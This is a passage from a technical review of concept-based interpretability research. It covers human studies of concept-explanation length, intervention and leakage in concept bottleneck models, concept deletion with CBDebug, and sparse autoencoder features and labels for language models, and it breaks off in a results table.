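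| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Share of present concepts that people recognised | Accuracy in predicting the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time overall and missed more of the concepts that were in the photograph. They spent less time on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with eight. Even at 1.4 seconds each, a list of 10,000 concepts would take about four hours per photograph.

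But prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. Individual scores varied widely within every group, so chance could easily explain both the eight-concept group's small lead and the concept groups' lead over the group with example images. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues also calculated accuracy from the concepts people marked, taking the scene with the highest running score as the prediction. The figures therefore measure how well people spotted concepts more than how well they understood the weights.

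The limit of 32 comes mainly from the second part of the study, which asked people what they preferred. Participants saw a chart of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts gave the network's actual answer. 33% of them chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8 and 21% chose 32. Only 6% chose 64, and the remaining 12% chose 4.

Of these participants, 94% preferred 32 concepts or fewer, but nobody had to use more than 32, so the study can't show that people do worse with more. The preferences also depended on how much accuracy the longer lists added, and one participant chose 32 because it was "the most correct". Ramaswamy and colleagues note that developers looking for faults in a model may accept longer lists than lay users.

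### Visible weights and missed errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) left the arithmetic to their participants, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues had software do it. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices, usually with help from a linear model.

All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, and everyone who had the model's help saw the same predictions. The model they were shown used either all eight facts or only bathrooms and floor area, and its weights were either visible or hidden. This setting is about as favourable as possible for a concept explanation, because the features are few, their names are accurate and the weights account for the whole prediction.

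In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw two weights were the best at guessing the prediction. Those who saw eight weights were the worst, and did worse than people who saw no weights at all. The second experiment repeated the first with lower prices and had the same result. (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked for the disadvantage of eight weights only after running the experiments, so it is weaker evidence than the advantage of two.)

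Understanding the two-weight model did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted the predictions.

The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the error less than people who could not. Showing the weights caused the harm, and the number of features seemed to make little difference.

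It disappeared in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got the warning, people who saw the weights did about as well as people who didn't see them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

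### What makes an explanation slow to read

Explanations can be complex in ways other than the number of items they contain. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared several kinds of complexity in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote sets of if-then rules about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether a change in the facts would alter the answer.

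The researchers varied the number of lines, the length of each line, how often the same condition appeared, and how many new terms the reader had to learn. A new term stood for a combination of conditions, much as a concept stands for a pattern in the pixels. Each new term added about six seconds to the time people needed for a correct answer, while each extra line added about one. Repeating conditions had no significant effect. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination in full each time than when they used a name defined separately.

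None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found a question harder probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. They also kept only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed a practice test, so the results leave out people who struggled with the task. The type of question did affect accuracy. Participants were less accurate when they had to say whether a change would alter the answer, which is close to what someone must do to predict or correct a model.

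The rules were not weighted sums, so the times don't transfer directly to concept lists. But they suggest that a list of familiar concepts, such as "bathtub", may be quicker to use than a much shorter list of unfamiliar ones. Most people would have to look up "rufous", and a feature from a sparse autoencoder has no everyday name until someone gives it one.

### Why working memory doesn't set the limit

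People who argue for short explanations often cite the limits of working memory, which holds information while we use it. George Miller argued in 1956 that it holds about seven items, and Nelson Cowan in 2001 put the number closer to four. On this view, an explanation should not contain more concepts than a person can keep in mind at once.

But readers don't have to memorize an explanation on a screen, because they can look back at it. A single item can also contain a lot of information. Lage and colleagues give the example of CIAFBINSA, which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. "Bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet" might be one item for someone who pictures the scene and several for someone who reads it word by word. Lage and colleagues conclude that only experiments with explanations can settle how short they need to be.

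Those experiments show no sudden drop in accuracy at four or seven. Lage and colleagues' participants were about as accurate with ten lines as with two, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found almost the same prediction accuracy with 32 concepts as with eight. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that eight weights were harder to use than two, but their participants had to multiply eight values by eight weights and keep a running total, which taxes memory. In the 32-concept study, a computer kept the total. Memory may therefore limit how much calculation an explanation can leave to the reader, but software can do that calculation instead.

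In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people working on optimisation tasks reported less mental demand with explanations than without them, whichever of three formats they saw.

### Making decisions with a concept model

Asking people to predict a model's answer tests their understanding of the model. In practice, people are more likely to want to find the right answer themselves, with the model as an adviser. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing and changing a model's concepts helps them do this.

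In one study, 12 dermatology clinicians looked at ten photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, which is a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model suggested a diagnosis and displayed 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", in a scrollable list. Each concept had a slider, and moving it updated the diagnosis.

The clinicians were right 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the model on the same photographs. Seven of them used the sliders, and 14 of their 93 changes altered the suggested diagnosis. These seven were 78.6% accurate and the other five 78.0%. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a useful benefit from the sliders. Every clinician saw the concepts, so the study can't show whether seeing them helped.

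The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played Blackjack with a model that recommended moves. With an accurate model, people who saw the model's concepts, such as the total value of their cards, chose the best move 91% of the time, compared with 85% for people who saw only the recommendation. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81% and 78%. Adding sliders brought no significant further improvement.

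In both studies, people's changes often made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's final answer, except with the less accurate Blackjack model. Furby and colleagues think the models and the participants gave the concepts different importance. These models also calculated the answer from the concepts with a small non-linear network, so people could not read a concept's effect from a fixed weight and had to find it by moving the slider.

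In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) criticise the Blackjack study for having only 13 people per group and for using continuous sliders for concepts that are either true or false. Their two studies had 705 participants and used a linear model with six yes-or-no concepts. In the first study, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the second, they told two species of sparrow apart by features such as a striped chest.

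Each participant classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The table shows how often people gave the right answer with different kinds of help:

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Suggested answer | 81% | 79% |
| Suggested answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Suggested answer and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement comes from the suggested answer. The concepts add another two to four points, but neither study found a significant overall difference between people who saw them and people who saw only the answer. The concepts did help with emails that the model got wrong, where people who saw them but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

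People mostly changed concepts for good reasons. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. But in each study, more than a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them, the group that could change concepts had an accuracy of 86% on the sparrows, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. The remaining participants may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because excluding people who never changed a concept made no difference in the email study.

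Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to see, and when people try changing them. The difference between the two tasks fits this, since it's easier to agree on whether a bird has a striped chest than on whether an email has an "operational tone". They also chose sparrow photographs that clearly showed all six features and checked the labels by hand, which nobody could do for thousands of concepts.

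Being able to change the concepts did not always make people trust the model more. In both studies, people who had changed at least one concept rated the model's ability to beat a human novice lower than people who saw only its answers did. But in Furby and colleagues' Blackjack study, players agreed with the model more after moving the sliders, though they did not choose significantly better moves. So greater trust, which Panousis and Marcos also measured, doesn't mean that people are making better decisions.

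### Experts, search tools and software that reads the list

Nearly all these participants were laypeople who spent a short time with an unfamiliar model and read every item on its list. An engineer responsible for a model might work with it for months and have a specific question. If she wants to know whether a bird classifier relies on backgrounds, she can search 10,000 concept names for "water", "sky" and "branch", sort the results by weight and ignore the rest. A large vocabulary may help her, because it's more likely to contain the concept she is looking for.

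Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues in which more complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people understand how it worked. But they also cite a 2015 study of clinical software in which very detailed explanations led doctors to rely on the software too much.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made expert use of the same weights that distracted their participants. They noticed that the model gave a large value to each bathroom, and used this to find apartments that would mislead it. However, they had built the model and had only eight weights to read.

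Their red warning is the closest any of these experiments came to testing software that directs a reader's attention. The warning worked, but the researchers wrote it themselves and already knew which apartments were unusual. They suggest training a second model to spot such cases and hiding the weights until the user asks for them, but tested neither.

Software that arranges an explanation for the reader can also arrange it badly. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) compared several ways to order the parts of an explanation for a recommendation. In English, people answered 86% of comprehension questions correctly with an order based on their own way of interpreting explanations, and 70% with one that a language model chose from a profile. They spent about 40 seconds on the explanation with either order. But in one of the four situations tested, the language model's order did better.

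A search tool also depends on accurate concept names. If "striped wings" has picked up information about the background through leakage, a search for "background" will miss that concept. A program that reads all 10,000 contributions and writes a summary could look for patterns beyond the names, but its user would need a way to check that the summary reflects what the model did.

None of these experiments tested such a program or a search tool. No participant had more than 32 concepts for a single prediction or more than four answers to choose from, and the only specialists were the 12 clinicians, who all had lists of the same length. Bogani and colleagues point out that concepts might help more in tasks with many classes, because people may be less sure of the answer, but that people would also have more concepts to read. No experiment compared how well engineers find a known fault in a model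 with thousands of concepts when they use concept explanations and when they use ordinary debugging tools.

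## Correcting a model through its concepts

Bogani and colleagues let people correct six concepts, and Furby and colleagues let clinicians correct 22. To study correction with longer lists of concepts, researchers usually replace the person with a program that holds the correct concept labels. These studies show how much a model could gain from corrections that are always right, and why correcting a concept can still leave the final answer wrong.

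### Overwriting a concept

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe intervention in three steps:

1. The concept layer computes an activation for each concept.
2. A person compares the activations with the photograph and overwrites any that are wrong.
3. The last layer recomputes the class scores from the edited list.

Suppose a photograph shows a woodpecker, but a shadow around its feet leads the concept layer to give "webbed feet" an activation of 0.8:

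| Concept | Activation | Weight for woodpecker | Weight for duck | Woodpecker contribution | Duck contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped wings | 0.9 | +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.80 | +0.45 |
| Webbed feet | 0.8 | −1.0 | +2.0 | −0.80 | +1.60 |
| Long bill | 0.6 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 1.30 | 2.05 |

The model predicts "duck". A person who sees that the feet aren't webbed changes the value for webbed feet from 0.8 to 0. This raises the woodpecker score to 2.10 and lowers the duck score to 0.45, so the prediction changes to "woodpecker".

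Because the weights are fixed, she could have worked this out in advance. A correction changes class A's lead over class B by

(wᴬ − wᴮ) × (new activation − old activation).

Here that is (−1.0 − 2.0) × (0 − 0.8) = 2.4, which is more than the duck's lead of 0.75.

When activations are probabilities, the person only has to enter 0 or 1. When they are scores with no fixed range, Koh and colleagues instead used the 5th or 95th percentile of the concept's scores in the training data. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) notes that SENN has no well-defined way to make such changes. Its concepts have no labels, so a person has no correct value to enter.

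### Corrections from a program that knows the labels

Koh and colleagues tested intervention on CUB, with 112 attributes in 28 groups such as wing colour. They trained several versions of the model. For the "independent" version, they trained the last layer on the true concept labels. For the "joint" version, they trained the two layers together, so the concepts could shift to suit the final task. Before any corrections, the independent model misclassified 24.0% of the birds and the joint model 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

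A program then replaced the predicted values with the true ones, one group at a time in random order. The error fell substantially, but only after several groups had been replaced. It fell further in the independent model than in the joint model, probably because the independent model's last layer had been trained on true values and the joint model's only on predicted ones.

On knee X-rays, correcting two of ten concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The last part of this model was a small non-linear network. When Koh and colleagues replaced it with a linear layer, the model was about as accurate before any corrections, but correcting concepts helped less, and the researchers could not explain why.

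In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) measured how much correcting concepts reduces a model's error on CUB. Correcting 43 randomly chosen concepts of the 112 halved the error, and correcting all of them brought it to zero.

The zero error is less impressive than it looks because both groups, like Barker and colleagues, gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, so a complete list of true labels practically identifies the species. When Shin and colleagues used each photograph's own labels, random corrections did not reduce the error. Even when they corrected the worst concept errors first, the error began to rise again after about ten corrections.

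Another problem is that researchers often set a concept to zero when the relevant part of the bird isn't visible, even though a black tern still has black wings when the photograph doesn't show them. When Shin and colleagues did this to photographs whose concepts the model had already predicted perfectly, the error rose to more than seven times its starting value.

People also make mistakes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares different sources of corrections on an artificial task in which models classify pictures of robots. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary CBM:

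| Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 83.9% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| "Expert" | 83.9% | 89.8% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 84.7% | 85.1% | 87.5% |

Up to one perfect correction per robot adds 11 points, but up to one correction from the language model adds less than one point. Experiments with perfect labels therefore give an upper limit on the benefit. The benefit from clinicians' corrections in Furby and colleagues' study was well below that limit, as most did not improve the final answers.

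Correcting concepts also can't make up for missing ones. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs with 22 usable concepts, Shin and colleagues found that the error was still around 29% after they corrected every concept. In artificial data with half of the concepts that determined the answer hidden, the error was still about 13% after full correction.

### Choosing which concepts to check

If a person takes five seconds to check a concept, checking all the concepts for one prediction takes about nine minutes with 112 concepts and about 47 hours with 33,732. The people who labelled CUB were faster, at about 0.7 seconds per concept, partly because they could settle a whole group of related attributes at once. Even at that speed, 33,732 concepts would take about six and a half hours.

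Someone or something therefore has to choose which concepts to check. The simplest rule is to start with the most uncertain, meaning those with activations closest to 0.5. Other rules estimate how much a correction would affect the answer. To see the difference, treat each activation p in the woodpecker example as the probability that the concept is present. The correction will be to 1 with probability p and to 0 with probability 1 − p, so on average it will change the woodpecker's lead over the duck, in one direction or the other, by

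2p(1 − p) × |wᴬ − wᴮ|.

| Concept | Activation | Distance from 0.5 | Average change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped wings | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Webbed feet | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.96 |
| Long bill | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.24 |

The uncertainty rule would select the bill to check. If the bird does have a long bill, the woodpecker score rises only to 1.50, and the model still predicts "duck". A rule based on the effect would select the feet, and checking them would fix the error.

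Shin and colleagues compared six rules for choosing which concepts to correct, including random choice and one that uses the true labels to find the largest concept errors. On CUB, choosing by uncertainty halved the error after 12 corrections instead of 43. After 20 corrections, it had lowered the error by more than 16 percentage points, compared with less than four for random choice. On SkinCon, the best practical rule was to choose the concept whose correction was expected to change the predicted class probabilities most, though its advantage over random choice was smaller. Sharing a budget of corrections across many photographs, so that the difficult ones got more, also helped.

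Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the cost of asking. Their rule, CooP, gives each concept a score of

α × uncertainty + β × effect on the answer − γ × cost,

asks about the concept with the highest score, and then recalculates. They tune α, β and γ on held-out examples. For chest X-rays, a question costs 1 if almost anyone could answer it, 3 if it is harder and 10 if it is hardest, so the rule avoids asking a radiologist when a cheaper question would do.

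CooP outperformed any fixed order of questions on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. The size of the advantage is unclear, because the paper in one place reports gains of 5–10% over "competitive baselines" after five questions and in another reports 20–25% over fixed orders. A rule that could see the correct class did noticeably better than CooP, so there is room for improvement.

One of the paper's examples shows a weakness of testing without people. For a bird with closed wings, CooP queries the wing shape, which the model can't infer from the photograph. The program can supply the shape from its labels, but a person looking at the same photograph probably couldn't identify it.

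Choosing which concepts to check takes little time compared with checking them. Estimating the effect of every concept means running the last layer about twice per concept, which would take about two seconds for 33,732 concepts at the speed Shin and colleagues measured for their small CUB layer. If a large model also needed about 11% of its concepts corrected to halve the error, a person would need five hours to check some 3,600 of them. None of these experiments shows whether the number of corrections needed grows in proportion to the vocabulary.

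### Training a model to use corrections

*Concept Embedding Models* (2022) introduces a design that represents each concept by a list of numbers, as De Santis and colleagues' later model does. For each photograph, the network computes two lists for concept i: c⁺, for when the concept is present, and c⁻, for when it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

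p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

A person corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two lists. An ordinary CBM is the special case in which c⁺ is the number 1 and c⁻ is 0.

The lists can carry information that the named concepts leave out. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on CUB with only a quarter of the concept groups, the embedding model was 75.5% accurate without corrections. An independently trained CBM reached 44.8%, and the two joint versions reached 59.7% and 68.4%.

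Their own model, IntCEM, is also trained to receive corrections. Training replaces some predicted concepts with their true values, and penalises a wrong answer more heavily after these corrections than before. A second network learns to choose which concept to correct next by imitating a rule that has access to the correct class. On CUB, correcting about a quarter of the concept groups, chosen at random, raised accuracy by roughly ten points. The second network's choices were as good as CooP's or better, and took as little as half the computing time.

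IntCEM's advantage comes partly from how it responds to corrections. After enough of them, IntCEM with randomly chosen concepts corrected was more accurate than an ordinary embedding model whose corrections were chosen by a rule that knows the correct class. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues warn that IntCEM also responds more to wrong or malicious corrections. They tested it on fairly small datasets and did not run a study with people.

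### Leakage after a correction

In a model with leakage, other concepts can still carry evidence for the old answer after a person corrects one. Suppose "long bill" also encodes a watery background. The person corrects the feet, sees a plausible value for the bill and leaves it alone, but the background still counts towards "duck". Overwriting "long bill" with its correct value would remove the background information, but this can make the model less accurate, because the last layer needs that information to classify some photographs correctly.

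Correcting a model's concepts can increase its error. Koh and colleagues saw a slight increase when they replaced predicted concepts with the true ones in an X-ray model trained to prioritize the final grade far above accurate concepts. Shin and colleagues found that corrections increased the error on SkinCon in models whose last layer had learned from predicted concepts, whichever rule they used to select the concepts to correct. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also reports that the error can rise when people correct several concepts, and attributes this to leakage.

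Training the last layer on true labels helps, but the model then starts out less accurate, with an error rate of 24.0% on CUB rather than 19.9%. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead adds a training penalty that limits how much irrelevant information the concept layer keeps. With this penalty, accuracy rose each time another group of concepts was corrected. Models with yes-or-no activations started with far lower accuracy and improved much more slowly over the first few corrections.

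Embedding models instead keep the leaked information available after a correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues detected more leakage in IntCEM than in CBMs or ordinary embedding models, and suggested that it may be a "healthy byproduct". The leakage improves accuracy but makes the model harder to interpret. Setting "webbed feet" to absent selects a list of numbers that differs from photograph to photograph, so people can't calculate the effect from a table of weights the way they could in the woodpecker example.

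Lists that don't depend on the photograph can fail too. ProbCBM, one of the models in *Measuring What Matters*, learned two lists for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". Its concept detector was no better than chance on two of the three concepts that determined the answer, so the two lists for each of these concepts ended up almost the same. The model gave every robot the same label, and correcting its concepts rarely changed that label.

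### Concepts that should change together

If a person changes "red wings" from absent to present but leaves "black wings" at 0.9, the last layer receives a combination that may never have appeared in training. The same can happen when a person changes only one of "has fur" and "is a mammal".

Koh and colleagues avoid the problem for wing colours by correcting the whole group at once. With this method, Shin and colleagues had to correct 11 of the 28 groups to halve the error when they chose groups at random, or 7 when they chose by uncertainty. Correcting whole groups was generally less effective than correcting the same number of single concepts from different groups, because the answers within a group overlap. Grouping also doesn't help with relationships between groups, such as the one between a bird's bill and its feet.

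*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) lets the model learn which concepts vary together. Instead of a separate prediction for each concept, it predicts a joint distribution with a covariance for every pair. In a normal distribution, changing concept a from its predicted score to a corrected one changes the expected score of concept b by

(covariance of a and b ÷ variance of a) × (corrected a − predicted a).

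If the ratio is 0.8 and a person raises the score for "has fur" by 3, the score for "is a mammal" automatically rises by 2.4. A wrong correction would spread in the same way. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a similar calculation and separates the choice of which concept to correct from the choice of its new value.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* finds that corrections work better in this design, and in one that predicts concepts in sequence, than in ordinary CBMs. It attributes this to the models' limits on leaked information, so modelling relationships between concepts may not be the main cause. The number of relationships also grows quickly with the number of concepts. A full covariance matrix has 6,328 distinct entries for 112 concepts and about 569 million for 33,732.

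### Predictions that bypass the concepts

A residual can also stop a correction from changing the answer. In the woodpecker example, suppose the model has a direct connection from the image to the answer that adds 2 points to "duck". Correcting the feet still improves the woodpecker's position by 2.4 points, but the duck stays ahead by 0.35. Koh and colleagues point out that such a connection may contain its own version of the concept, so a person can't change that concept in isolation. They suggest restricting the connection during training, but did not test this.

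*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests for bypassing by entering wrong concept values as well as right ones. A model that stays accurate when most of its concept values are wrong must be getting the answer some other way. Models that relied more on their concepts gained more accuracy from the right values and lost more from the wrong ones.

### Deleting a concept from the model

Each of these corrections fixes only one prediction. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model wrongly labels a picture "barbershop" because the concept "a sign that says barbershop" is strongly active, although there is no such sign. Setting the activation to zero corrects the label for that picture, but the model can make the same mistake on other pictures.

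In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) try to repair the model itself. One of their tests uses Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A model can score well by recognising the background but fail on a waterbird in a forest. They therefore measure accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

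Six computer science graduate students looked through each model's concepts and marked those unrelated to the birds. The researchers then set the weights of these concepts to zero. They tried this on post-hoc CBM, which uses text concepts, and on PIP-Net, whose concepts are image patches:

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 71.9% |
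| After deleting concepts | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| After deleting and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| After deleting and CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Deletion alone made post-hoc CBM worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that with only 10 to 30 concepts in use, the model had relied on backgrounds so heavily that it had learned little else. PIP-Net, which used 100 to 200 concepts, did better. Ordinary retraining restored the reliance on backgrounds through other concepts. After the students had removed concepts such as "beach", "lake" and "forest", the retrained post-hoc CBM relied on "water" and "bamboo".

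CBDebug, their own method, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It records how active these concepts are in each training photograph, then trains a small classifier to distinguish the real pairings of activations and bird labels from randomly shuffled ones. Each photograph gets a weight of η/(1 − η) in retraining, where η is the estimated probability that its pairing came from the shuffled set. A waterbird on water gets a low weight because it is typical of the real data, while a waterbird on grass gets a high one. CBDebug also mixes images of the deleted concepts into the low-weight photographs to make backgrounds less reliable clues.

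The post-hoc CBM result varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The test was also easier than ordinary debugging, because the researchers had added likely background concepts to the vocabulary and told the students to look for misleading ones. Even so, the students' choices agreed only 51% of the time for the text concepts, compared with 98% for the image patches.

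When k is large, repairing the model makes better use of a person's time than checking individual predictions. Reading 33,732 concept names at five seconds each takes 47 hours but is needed only once, whereas checking every activation takes 47 hours for each prediction. A language model can also pick out the misleading concepts. When GPT-3.5 did this for post-hoc CBM, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy to 58.3%, at least as high as with the students' choices.

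A large vocabulary, however, makes the deletion less likely to last. If an engineer deleted 500 background concepts from LF-CBM's ImageNet model, the remaining 4,023 would outnumber the 2,048 backbone outputs, so the last layer could normally reproduce the original class scores exactly. Retraining on the same photographs could therefore restore the reliance on backgrounds, and it would be hidden because the list would no longer contain any background concepts. Changing the training data, as CBDebug does, addresses this directly, but Enouen and Galhotra tested it only on models that used at most about 200 concepts.

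CBDebug also assumes that a misleading concept is misleading for every class. That works when the classes are two kinds of bird, but in ImageNet "water" is a poor reason to answer "duck" and a good reason to answer "lakeshore". The engineer would therefore have to delete individual weights instead of whole concepts, and LF-CBM's last layer has 4.5 million possible weights.

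## Features extracted from language models after training

Most of the models discussed so far classify photographs, and their designers built a concept layer into them or added one. A large language model usually has no such layer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers represents a token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called an activation vector. These numbers have no labels, and a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Anyone who wants a list of concepts for such a model therefore has to extract it after training.

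Researchers usually extract features from trained language models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which M-CBM also uses to get its image concepts. SAEs have produced dictionaries of millions of features, so they are the largest test so far of whether people can use very long concept lists.

### Rewriting an activation vector as a short sum

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector x and calculates an activation for each of m features:

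z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

where σ sets low values to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the features that remain active:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b_dec.

Each d is a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as x. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The method relies on the hypothesis that a network can represent more concepts than the vector has entries, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time.

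This sum looks like the one in a linear-concept architecture, but it produces an activation vector, not an output score. Later layers transform that vector non-linearly, so the size of a feature's term doesn't show how much the feature contributed to the answer. The sum is also only an approximation, because no feature describes the residual error e = x − x̂. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, count this approximation among the limits of explaining a model after training.

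To steer the model, an engineer sets the activation of one feature f to a chosen value α, rebuilds the vector and adds the error back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use this procedure. The terms for all the other features cancel, which leaves

new x = x + (α − z_f)d_f.

Steering with an SAE therefore means adding a multiple of one direction to the activation vector. Other methods can find such a direction with less compute, which makes them alternatives to SAEs for steering.

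### Dictionary size and feature splitting

The first SAEs for language models, in 2023, were trained on small models and found features for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. Researchers who work with open models use smaller dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension of the activation vector, which gave 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B.

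Far fewer features are active at once. Korznikov and colleagues trained versions with 80 to 320 active features per token, or about 0.1% to 0.4% of the smaller dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen used dictionaries of about 131,000 features with only 10 or 11 active per token. But these figures are for a single layer. At 80 per token, a 500-token page produces 40,000 feature activations in one layer, and Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers.

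In a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting, so the size of a dictionary isn't a count of the concepts in the model. A small dictionary might have a single feature for birds, while a larger one has separate features for ducks, birdsong and birds on coats of arms. The labels become more precise, but an engineer who wants to suppress everything about birds has to find all the bird features.

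The sparsity penalty can also keep a broad feature from activating on some of the text it should cover. Suppose text about woodpeckers produces the vector b + w, where b and w are perpendicular unit vectors for birds and woodpeckers. If the dictionary has one feature for each, both have an activation of 1, and the penalty is 2λ. A single unit-length feature halfway between b and w can rebuild the same vector with an activation of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.4λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the "birds" feature stays at zero for woodpeckers although it responds to other birds. Researchers call this feature absorption. A reader who finds "birds" inactive could wrongly conclude that the text has nothing to do with birds.

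Korznikov and colleagues also cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, so the list of features depends partly on the random values that training starts from.

### Labels written by language models

At five seconds per label, a person would need about 182 hours to read 131,072 labels and more than 47,000 hours to read 34 million. Language models therefore write the labels, and researchers increasingly have them search the lists too. Korznikov and colleagues used a common procedure for labelling:

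1. Collect up to 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a second copy of GPT-4o-mini, along with 50 new passages that activate the feature and 50 that don't.
4. Score the label by how often the second copy sorts the passages correctly.

The score measures how well a feature's label predicts when the feature is active. Features from a fully trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) averaged 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The score doesn't measure whether the feature affects the output in the way its label suggests.

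An average score can also hide the worst labels. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out that researchers usually sample features at random, so a feature that is almost never active counts as much as one active in much of the text. The frequent features can be among the hardest to interpret. Smith and colleagues tried weighting the score by how often each feature is active, which is closer to what someone sees when looking up the features for a particular sentence. They also noted that weak activations often don't fit the label, which is a problem for a procedure that starts from the strongest ones.

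Jørgensen and Hansen check labels by steering. If raising a feature called "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label describes an effect of the feature as well as a correlation. This takes much more computation, because for each feature the model has to write many answers at several steering strengths, and a language model has to grade them.

### How well random features score

Korznikov and colleagues questioned whether high scores mean that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. They first built artificial data from 3,200 known directions. Each vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 of those directions. They then trained four types of SAE on this data, each with a dictionary of exactly 3,200 directions.

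When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, each of the four SAE types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and nearly all of those were common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features per vector, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its data fairly well using features that don't match the true directions. It is most likely to miss rare concepts, which an auditor may care about most.

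For real language models nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had random parts. In one version, the directions kept their random starting values throughout training. In another, the encoder's weights did. In a third, the directions could move, but only a limited distance from where they started. These are the main results:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
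|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
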